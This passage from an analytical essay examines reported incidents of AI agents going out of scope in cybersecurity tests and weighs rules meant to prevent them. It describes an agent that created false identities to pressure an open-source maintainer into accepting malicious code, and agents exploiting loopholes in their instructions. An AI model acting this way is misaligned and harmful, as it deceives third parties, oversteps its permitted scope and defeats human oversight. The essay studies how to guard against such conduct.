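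In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. A maintainer recognised the danger and refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempt from succeeding.

The scope rule in the table would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the test, because the agents needed the internet to download tools. A workable rule would have had to permit downloads but forbid opening accounts, posting code or writing to strangers, so its drafters would have needed to know which tools the challenge required and where agents could get them. AISI says it now intends to build such finer controls.

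AISI had not instructed the agents to avoid manipulating people or to use the internet only for tools, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published instructions and concluded that the models seemed to have found loopholes without breaking any rules. A commenter on his post quotes a line that urged agents to try different methods and tools if their first approach failed.

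If Schneier is right, the instructions lacked the kind of rule that a generic list is supposed to supply. Such a rule could have been written beforehand, since companies that hire security testers normally agree with them in writing on which systems they may attack and whether they may deceive the staff.

The rule "Never use a false identity with anyone who has not agreed to it" would have needed even less local information. It could apply unchanged to a bank's assistant, a research agent or a hacking test. The drafters would only have to list the people who had agreed, and usually there would be none. This rule would have forbidden the pressure on the maintainer even if someone had put the project on the scope list by mistake.

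A verifier would still need a version it could check. A definition of deception based on the agent's intentions would be hard to apply, because AISI doesn't know when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent seemed to believe, mistakenly, that the project was connected to its task. A ban on creating accounts would avoid the question of intent, but it would also stop an honest agent from signing up for a service its user wanted, unless the drafters listed that service as an exception.

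### Harm inside the scope

All three disclosures involved breaches of the scope rule, but they aren't a fair sample of dangerous behaviour, so they don't show that this one-sentence rule covers most of it. Reviewers can search for unauthorised access in network logs and records of what an agent did, but two of the organisations in Anthropic's report had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and it had yet to reach the third. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI has no single event that would appear in an incident report.

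The incidents also come from unusual work, in which every agent had instructions to break into something and the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, but those also arose in cybersecurity tests. Nobody can use these incidents to estimate how often an agent that manages a warehouse or advises a minister would leave its scope, or how much of the harm it might do would involve doing so.

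Many of the worst catastrophes would not require a system to leave its scope. The president has authority over the drones she sends to parliament, and each of the ten thousand pumps has permission to draw from the aquifer. A terrorist using a protein tool may be a paying customer, and the tool affects only his screen. The scope rule stops a system from seizing a power grid outside its scope, but not from misusing one it has been given. Drafters would need further rules about what a system may do to the things in A, and they would have to know about elections, groundwater and proteins to fill in those rules.
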